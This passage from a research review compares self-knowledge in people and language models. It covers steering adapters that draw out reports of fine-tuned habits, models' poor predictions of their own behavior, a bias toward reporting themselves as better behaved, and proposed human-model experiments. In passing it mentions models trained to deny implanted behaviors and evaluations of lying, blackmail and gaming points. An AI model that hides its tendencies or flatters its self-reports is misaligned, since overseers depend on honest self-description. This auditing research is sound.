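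Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapters keep the direction for a behavior active while the model describes itself. They train a separate one for each model, using its fine-tuning data. The direction *v* is the average difference between the model's activations on its training prompts and on ordinary prompts, just before it answers. They then train the adapter on the beginnings of self-descriptions, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". Part of the loss is

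max(0, 0.2 − cos(*h*, *v*))

where *h* is the model's activation while it writes the description. This is zero once the cosine similarity between *h* and *v* reaches 0.2.

Activating the direction can also make the model perform the behavior. When the researchers strongly activated one model's direction for French without an adapter, nearly all its answers were in French, including one that denied having any unusual characteristics. The full method therefore also trains the model to continue the openings as ordinary text, and penalizes activations typical of performing the behavior instead of describing it in English.

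The new adapters' hit rate averaged 0.66, including the control, up from 0.39 for the earlier adapter, and the share of false reports fell to 29%. Performance was still uneven, with a hit rate of only 0.13 for German nationalism. The hit rate is also a generous measure. For the French answers, 89% of questions produced at least one clear description in English, but only 57% of individual answers were clear descriptions.

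Since the method uses the fine-tuning data, it might reveal what is in the data rather than what the model learned. To check this, the researchers applied it at five stages in the training of the model that answers in French. At the first two stages, when the trigger had little or no effect, the hit rate was at most 0.08. It rose above 0.50 once the model had mostly learned the behavior. The data were the same at every stage, so the reports depended on how much the model had learned, although this doesn't rule out causal bypassing.

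Both kinds of adapter are meant to reveal the behavior, not its trigger. Many otherwise correct reports included an invented trigger, for example that the model switches to French when someone greets it in Spanish.

### Three reasons for a missing report

A model may fail to describe a behavior because the relevant information is not available when it answers. This is most likely with triggers, because fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the responses, while the trigger appears only in the user's messages. Shenoy and colleagues give this as the reason none of their models named the code in which it answered harmful requests. It may also explain why Wang and colleagues' model could not report having a trigger. Information about the imaginary characters' preferences was probably also unavailable early in training, when a model could choose correctly but not yet describe its choices.

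In other cases the information is available, but the model gives a standard answer about being helpful and harmless. Nobody had trained the model that answers in French to deny doing so, and the right adapter could get a description from it. Kutsyk and Zieliński attribute the standard answer to the extensive training that teaches chatbots how to present themselves, which is plausible, though they did not test it by removing that training. In a small trial, a steered model described its French answers in 2 of 500 attempts. It did so in 3 of 36 when the researchers began the answer with phrases such as "Yes. Sometimes I respond in", though such openings also hint at what to say.

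The model may also have learned to deny the behavior, as the AuditBench models did. An outsider could not easily distinguish such a denial from the standard answer, because the model claims to be an ordinary assistant in both cases. The researchers can tell them apart because they did the training.

If an adapter gets a model to accurately report behaviors the adapter was not trained on, the information was somewhere in the model, but a lack of accurate reports does not show that the information was missing. The earlier adapter never got a correct description of answering in French, and the information would have seemed to be missing if a second method had not succeeded.

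### Behavior that nobody implanted

A developer usually wants to know how a model will behave after ordinary training, when no one has planted a habit in it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this case in September 2026 with six smaller models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested each of these three with and without reasoning before it answered, which made twelve entries in total.

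The nine evaluations measured demographic bias, exam accuracy, giving up a correct answer when a user objects, picking a wrong answer because it earns more points, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, passing customers to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. Each evaluation had several conditions, such as the exam subjects in the test of giving up correct answers. For that test, the researchers measured how often a model gave up correct answers in each subject, asked it to predict these rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

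Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject, but it did, more often in some subjects than in others. When it saw the actual questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behavior. The average behavior of the other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37, even though calculating it didn't require asking Llama anything.

The table shows the average correlations across models and evaluations.

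| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance, so it does not show that models understand AI agents in general better than they understand themselves. But asking a model about itself brought no detectable benefit. Its answers also fitted the behavior of other models (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27).

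When a model was shown its own past results, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with its actual behavior. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, predicted that model's behavior better, with a correlation of 0.28. The useful information was in the record, and the model had no advantage in using it to predict its own behavior.

If all models behaved alike, a generic description would be as good as a personal one and the comparison would reveal nothing. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behavior was its own:

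self-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. For exam accuracy it was only about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard. For demographic bias it was 0.76, so a model had plenty to know about itself. Yet when the model could see the exact items, asking about the model itself gave a correlation of 0.26, the same as asking about AI agents in general.

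The results do not rule out all self-knowledge. Predictions based on the exact items added a little information beyond the average behavior of other models, with a partial correlation of 0.12, though some of that may come from reading the items well. In the long tasks with tools, the models saw only the opening situation, so they may have predicted poorly because they could not foresee how a long conversation would go, even if they had some self-knowledge. The leading models' self-reports were no better than the smaller models' on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, but the margin of error was too wide to exclude a modest improvement.

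### A flattering bias

Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general did change the rates they gave. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models given only a description of the situation put their own rate 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. When models were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher, so they were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar did this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

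The wording of the questions may cause part of the bias. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers to questions about what "you" would do were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general. A question about what someone would do can sound like a request for a policy ("I would not"), while a question about agents in general sounds like a request for an estimate.

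If models knew their own tendencies but were reluctant to admit them, a less incriminating question should reveal that knowledge. The researchers tried a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model says how many items on a list it would do, but not which ones. On four evaluations, the resulting estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with behavior. Asking about AI agents in general also removed much of the bias, but revealed nothing specific to the model. Reluctance evidently lowers the numbers models report about themselves, but it seems to hide little self-knowledge.

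### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by fine-tuning them on records of their own answers. They focused on each model's tendency to say yes, measured by how much more often it endorsed a behavior when that meant answering "yes" rather than "no". They then tested the models on 40 categories of question they had left out of the training.

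The models learned to predict this tendency better, but the training also changed it. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its old behavior (correlation 0.949) better than its new behavior (0.851). Gemma 4 31B's behavior changed less than half as much, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.949 with its new behavior. The researchers could repeat the process with new records, but each round might change the behavior again.

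This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that models' explanations changed along with their behavior. But those models explained their answers to particular questions, while Blandfort and Pawar's had to state a rate for a whole category of questions.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis about why this could matter, though they did not look inside the models to test it. When a model processes one question, its activations already contain information about the answer it will give, and training can connect that information to a report. A tendency across many situations may be different, because the weights may produce it one answer at a time without the overall rate being present in the activations for any one situation. In that case, training can only teach the model the rate as a fact about itself, which becomes outdated when the behavior changes.

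### Why the successes and failures are compatible

Training a model only on gambles may keep the concept of risk active all the time. A general tendency would then be present whenever the model answers a question. Blandfort and Pawar think ordinary tendencies are not present in this way. Ordinary training mixes a huge variety of examples, and probably no single concept underlies a model's habit of giving way more often in one exam subject than in another.

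The two kinds of experiment also test different things. Fine-tuned models usually have to state the direction of a tendency. Blandfort and Pawar mainly measure how well a model predicts where its behavior is more or less common, regardless of the overall level. Suppose a model gives way on 60% of law questions and 40% of physics questions, and predicts 50% for both. Its overall estimate is accurate, but it scores zero because it predicts no difference between subjects. Their models also predicted the overall level badly, but that alone would not have produced the low correlations.

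A generic description may fit an ordinary model fairly well, but it can't explain why a model calls itself risk-seeking after one kind of training and cautious after the opposite kind. The successful experiments are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's self-description to match a new tendency, but weak evidence about tendencies the model already had. Shenoy's unaided models often fail to mention newly trained behaviors too, at least when the question doesn't say what to look for.

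## Comparing people and models on similar terms

The original contrast is between people who learned an arbitrary rule and models that learned a tendency with a familiar name. The difference could come from the learner or from what was learned, and telling which requires two more kinds of evidence. Researchers have asked models to state arbitrary rules, which the models often failed to do, and have asked people to describe their own tendencies.

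### People describing their own preferences

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested people much as Plunkett and colleagues tested models. Adam Morris worked on both papers. In each of three studies, 300 Americans made 100 choices between two options. In two of them, the options were rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

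Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and indicated which direction they preferred. The researchers estimated each person's actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other, and 0.57 for movies, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

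About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could score close to 1 just by naming it. Without these people, the average correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When researchers described the homes study to 147 decision scientists, the scientists underestimated the result, predicting an average correlation of 0.44.

People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. The researchers explained three shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone, and asked participants whether they had used each one. Between 35% and 47% gave a fully correct answer, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

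To test whether people were only inferring their preferences from their own choices, the researchers showed each person's choices to someone else and paid these observers for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so people knew something about their preferences that observers did not infer from the choices. This knowledge may have come from introspection or from memories of similar decisions. Morris and colleagues think memories probably don't explain all of it, since people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate.

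Plunkett and colleagues note that the human figure of about 0.80 is close to what their models reached after training in self-report. But the comparison is rough:

- People described preferences they already had, while the models' preferences were new and random.
- People could remember their choices, while the models reported in separate prompts.
- The human figure is an average of correlations calculated for each person, while the models' figure pools the weights of 100 characters.

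The study also provides little evidence about free reports. Morris and colleagues asked people to describe their choices in their own words before rating the attributes, but did not analyze those descriptions.

People seemed to know themselves less well in a student thesis by Farber (2026), in which 471 participants each made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute estimated to matter most in their choices, compared with 11% expected by chance. However, 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, so some participants counted as wrong may have been right. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed many.

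### Attitudes that show only in response times

In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and pictures with two keys. Psychologists infer a favorable attitude to a group if someone responds faster when the group shares a key with pleasant words. Many psychologists have thought that these attitudes are unconscious.

People can nevertheless predict their results. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 studies in which people predicted how their results would differ across five pairs of social groups. The average within-person correlation between predictions and results, after a statistical correction, was 0.56. It was higher in laboratory studies (0.61) than online (0.37). The original experimenter ran or closely supervised all 17 studies, so fully independent replications would be useful.

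People already know a good deal about their views of familiar social groups, and may use that knowledge to predict their results on speed tests of attitudes. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, removed this source of information by creating new attitudes in the laboratory. They pushed people's stated attitudes and their speed test results in opposite directions. People's predictions were either unrelated to their test results or accurate only when their stated attitudes happened to match those results.

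*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* reports eight experiments of this kind with 6,794 participants. On average, people's predictions followed their stated attitudes. The association between predictions and test results was 0.38 among people whose stated and implicit attitudes agreed and 0.11 among those whose attitudes conflicted.

These experiments are the closest human counterpart to fine-tuning, because the experimenter creates the tendency that people then report. They suggest that people are bad at reporting a new tendency when it contradicts something they believe about themselves. This difficulty did not arise for models trained on gambles, because their training did not also teach them to call themselves cautious. A fairer comparison might be with the models that gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned.

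The experiments do not show that people are generally unaware of their attitudes. Gawronski and Corneille (2024) reviewed the research in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* and found surprisingly little strong evidence that people are unaware of their attitudes, what caused them, or how they affect behavior.

### Reasons that anyone could have given

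Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the best-known case against self-knowledge. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked.

In another study, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the average frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers with remarks such as "My mother uses Tide."

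Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behavior by asking what would plausibly cause it, which gives the right answer when the real cause is a plausible one. If so, observers who know the same common theories about what causes behavior should explain it as well as the people themselves do.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who had not read the application estimated how each detail would affect ratings.

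For ratings of intelligence, participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and observers' estimates correlated at 0.98. For ratings of how likable, sympathetic or flexible the applicant was, the correlations for participants' reports were between −0.31 and 0.14, and observers were no more or less accurate.

These correlations compare group averages on only five details. Since each participant read only one version of the application, nobody could measure how a detail had affected a particular person. Someone with unusual but accurate knowledge of her own reasons would have had little influence on the average. Critics who reanalyzed the data concluded that participants had access to some of their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson say they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong.

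Morris and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each influence, and found that people reported their own weights more accurately than observers did. Their task was also easier in one respect, because participants had a list of possible influences. Shoppers comparing stockings had no such list, and the idea that position affected their choice would have seemed absurd to them. People seem able to say how much an influence mattered if they already have it in mind, but not to notice one they would never have suspected.

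### The four combinations

| | Tendencies with familiar names | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| People | Report how much they care about listed attributes, with average correlations from 0.57 to 0.86, but overlook influences that seem implausible | Judge about 65% of letter strings correctly and recognize parts of the grammar, but cannot state it |
| Models | Name a trained taste for gambles and report random preferences with correlations of 0.50 and 0.54, but predict their ordinary habits poorly | State some simple functions and identify famous cities, but usually fail when a rule has several parts or no label |

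In each row, the learner does better in the left column than in the right. People and models differ less than they appeared to in the original contrast, although the scores come from different tasks and are not on a common scale. The remaining difference has several possible explanations.

### Whether the answer has a ready word

If the main obstacle is a lack of words, both people and models should be able to describe what they have learned when a familiar word fits it, and fail when none does.

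The evidence from people is more about learning than about reporting what was learned. In *Using Language to Discover Categories*, Zettersten and Lupyan had people learn to sort images made up of colors or shapes. The categories always had the same structure, but some people got colors or shapes that are easy to name in English, and others got ones that are hard to name. People learned faster and more accurately when the colors or shapes were easy to name.

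*Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) also reports that people learned categories better when the colors were easy to name, such as red, than when they were hard to name, such as mauve. The study tested 90 adults and 97 children aged four to six. A typical adult given easily named colors would do better than about 86% of adults given hard-to-name ones. The effect in children was about half as large. Children who knew more of the difficult color words learned the difficult categories better, which suggests that the words themselves help.

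This is probably because a name lets people form and test a hypothesis such as "the red ones". Someone who learns by testing a hypothesis in words can repeat those words afterwards. *Comparing methods of category learning* also found that people learned categories better when they could describe the items in short verbal rules.

However, people can invent vocabulary they lack. In *Implicit and explicit processes in phonological concept learning* (2020), 1,337 people learned patterns in the sounds of invented words, such as all the consonants being made with the lips. People with no training in linguistics discovered such features and made up names for them.

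Having words for a behavior or rule also doesn't guarantee that people or models will report it. No shopper said "the one on the right," though the phrase is easy to say. Most of Williams and Xue's participants did not report that certain words went only with living things. Similarly, models trained to answer in French after a rare string of characters did not mention French when asked about themselves. Having the right word makes a correct report possible, but something still has to prompt its use. For a model trained only on gambles, either the question about lotteries or a concept of risk that training has left active may do this.

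### Whether models get easier questions

A second explanation is that researchers hold people to a stricter standard than models. They typically ask people to state a whole grammar and count anything less as a failure, but they often ask models to choose between two words and count any score above chance as a success. Students do know something about the grammar by the standard used for models. If researchers applied the standard for people to GPT-4o, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that it cannot state its preferences.

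If different questions explain the contrast between people and models, the contrast should shrink when both get the same questions. The wording of the questions matters for both. Many of Williams and Xue's participants recognized a rule that they had not written down, and Shenoy and colleagues' unaided models rarely described their behavior when the questions gave no hint of it.

But easier questions do not explain every success. GPT-3.5 named the city that a code number stood for without being given a list of options. When people choose among given answers about a grammar, they still show knowledge of only fragments of it.

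Ma and Xu's study had the opposite mismatch. They gave models seven questions from a human experiment on letter strings. The people had picked from multiple-choice answers, but the models had to answer in their own words, so we cannot tell from the scores who knew more.

### Whether models see more examples

Models often train on thousands of examples, while a student may see 20 strings six times each. If the amount of practice explains why models can describe what they learned and people often can't, models should describe their behavior worse after less training, and people should describe the rules better after more practice.

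The best support comes from Atkinson and colleagues, whose model chose well long before it could describe its preferences. People also learn more fragments of a grammar in longer experiments.

But the number of examples is a poor guide to which learners can say what they have learned. The training set for risk contained only 288 questions, and Plunkett's models saw 50 choices for each character. In Nissen and Bullemer's experiment, participants went through the sequence 80 times. Native speakers have heard far more sentences than these models saw training examples, yet they still cannot state most rules of their grammar.

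It is also unclear whether to count what learners knew beforehand. A model has already processed an enormous amount of text about risk before fine-tuning, so a few hundred gambles may only have to strengthen a concept it has. Adults also know about risk before an experiment begins, but neither learner knows a newly invented grammar. This again points to familiarity with the answer as the explanation.

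### Whether the same system acts and speaks

The last explanation is that a language model uses the same weights to choose a gamble and to describe itself, whereas people may learn to press keys or judge strings in a system separate from the one that produces speech.

Many psychologists have proposed two such systems. *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* illustrates the difference with two categories. People can put the rule for a category of round objects into words. A category whose members are mostly small, mostly round and mostly shiny has no single defining feature, and people may learn it gradually by associating features with responses.

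The two-system account predicts that people who learn through words should improve suddenly when they find the rule, and should then be able to state it. Others should improve gradually, without being able to state a rule. *Implicit and explicit processes in phonological concept learning* tested this in nine experiments. In the five with single-feature rules, people who stated the correct rule did better on new words. Sudden improvement appeared in only three of those five and in none of the four with more complex patterns. Many people also reported using more than one approach, so an experimenter can't assume that a task engages only one system.

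Patients with amnesia can learn a grammar with almost no memory of the strings they learned it from, which further supports the view that learning produces more than one body of knowledge. But in healthy people, a single body of knowledge measured by two imperfect tests can produce much of the same evidence.

Different parts of a language model can also do different work. Atkinson and colleagues found that some models relied on different layers for choosing and for reporting. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge, meaning that a structure inside the model corresponds to a rule and guides its behavior, although the model does not represent the rule explicitly. On this view, a rule that guides a model's behavior can also affect what the model says about itself, because both depend on the same weights, but it may not.

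Separate systems may well explain why people in the sequence task can say so little, but not why GPT-3 could follow a rule about the word "sharp" without stating it, or why people describe their taste in homes fairly well. The explanation fits the result about homes only if choosing a home already involves the system that produces speech, which is plausible because people make such choices deliberately.

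### An experiment that would match them

No published study appears to have compared people and models on the same learned grammar and the same learned tendency. The closest attempts are by Ma and Xu, who did not train their models, and by Zheng and colleagues, who tested only seven people.

A matched experiment should vary the material independently of how easy the rule is to name. Otherwise, lotteries might produce better reports than letter strings just because people and models are more used to discussing money. In all four conditions of the following design, each example is a pair of options with one marked.

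| Material | Rule with an easy description | Rule without one |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | The marked string begins and ends with the same letter | The marked string follows the grammar, and the other breaks it |
| Lottery tickets | The marked ticket is the riskier one | The marked ticket scores higher on a formula with five random weights |

For half the learners with an easy rule, the experimenters would reverse it, so that the marked string begins and ends with different letters or the marked ticket is the safer one. This would keep a learner from succeeding by giving the most natural answer. The tickets would differ in price, prize, chance of winning, wait before the draw and time allowed for claiming. The experimenters would use the same formula as Plunkett and colleagues.

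For the grammar, the experimenters could keep the map that Dienes, Perruchet and their colleagues used but assign new letters at random for each learner, so that a model could not rely on descriptions of the original strings. For example, one learner would see MTTVRX as KWWFBP. The map produces 108 strings of three to eight letters, enough for 50 study pairs and 50 test pairs without repeating a grammatical string.

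The experiment would need about 100 people in each condition. For every person, the experimenters would fine-tune a separate adapter on exactly the examples that person saw. Each pair of learners would then go through the same steps:

1. **Study.** The person sees the 50 examples three times, for eight seconds each, as a memory task lasting 20 minutes. The model learns to name the marked option. The experimenters save a copy after every pass through the examples.
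2. **Test.** Both choose between the options in 50 new pairs, without feedback. After each choice, they place a high or low bet on it. The experimenters then select the saved copy whose score is closest to the person's, so that differences in performance do not distort the comparison of reports.
3. **Free report.** Both answer the question "What decides which option you choose?" and mention anything they suspect, however doubtful. The model's prompt contains no examples. A second question asks what the marked options had in common.
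4. **Forced choice.** Both pick the rule from four descriptions. For an easy rule, the three wrong ones are its reverse, a second simple rule about the same material (for instance, that the marked ticket is the cheaper one) and the reverse of that second rule. For a hard rule, they are the same map with its letters rearranged, or the same formula with different weights.
5. **Details.** Both answer questions about parts of the rule, such as which letters can follow K or whether a higher price counts for or against a ticket.

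The free report has to come before the forced choice because the four descriptions would reveal the rule. The bets also test whether learners know when they are right. According to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, Persaud and colleagues found that people who judged strings better than chance did not bet to their advantage until they learned the rules.

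To give partial credit for free reports, an untrained model would apply each one literally to the 50 test pairs and guess where it gives no answer. A report that mentions only a few useful fragments would then score above chance, as it should. The experimenters could put all the scores on one scale with

*k* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

where *s* is the share of correct answers and *c* is the share expected from guessing. Suppose a learner chooses correctly in 65% of the test pairs, and its report gives the right answer in 56%. Since guessing gives 50%, *k* is 0.30 for the choices and 0.12 for the report, so the report captures 40% of what the learner used. On the forced choice, where guessing gives 25%, a group would need 47.5% correct answers to reach 0.30.

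Two control groups would answer the same questions. The first, people and models that studied no examples, would show how well learners could answer from common sense alone. The second, observers, would read another learner's 50 test choices and describe that learner's rule with the choices still in view. If the learners did no better than the observers, their reports would not be evidence of privileged access.

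One mismatch would remain, because people can remember examples when they report, while a model has none in its prompt, though it may have memorized some. Asking half of the people again a week later would show whether their descriptions last longer than their memory of the examples.

The experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between people and models in how much their accuracy on forced choices falls when a rule is hard to name. This assumes 100 learners of each kind in every condition, accuracy near 50%, and results combined across strings and tickets. Detecting a smaller difference would require a larger experiment.

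If vocabulary is the main obstacle, both people and models should report the easy rules much better than the hard ones, whatever the material. If people and models differ because they were asked different questions, they should score about equally once they answer the same ones. Testing later copies of each model would show whether extra practice improves its reports more than its choices. If people still described even the easy rules worse than models that chose equally well, separate systems for acting and speaking would be the most likely explanation.
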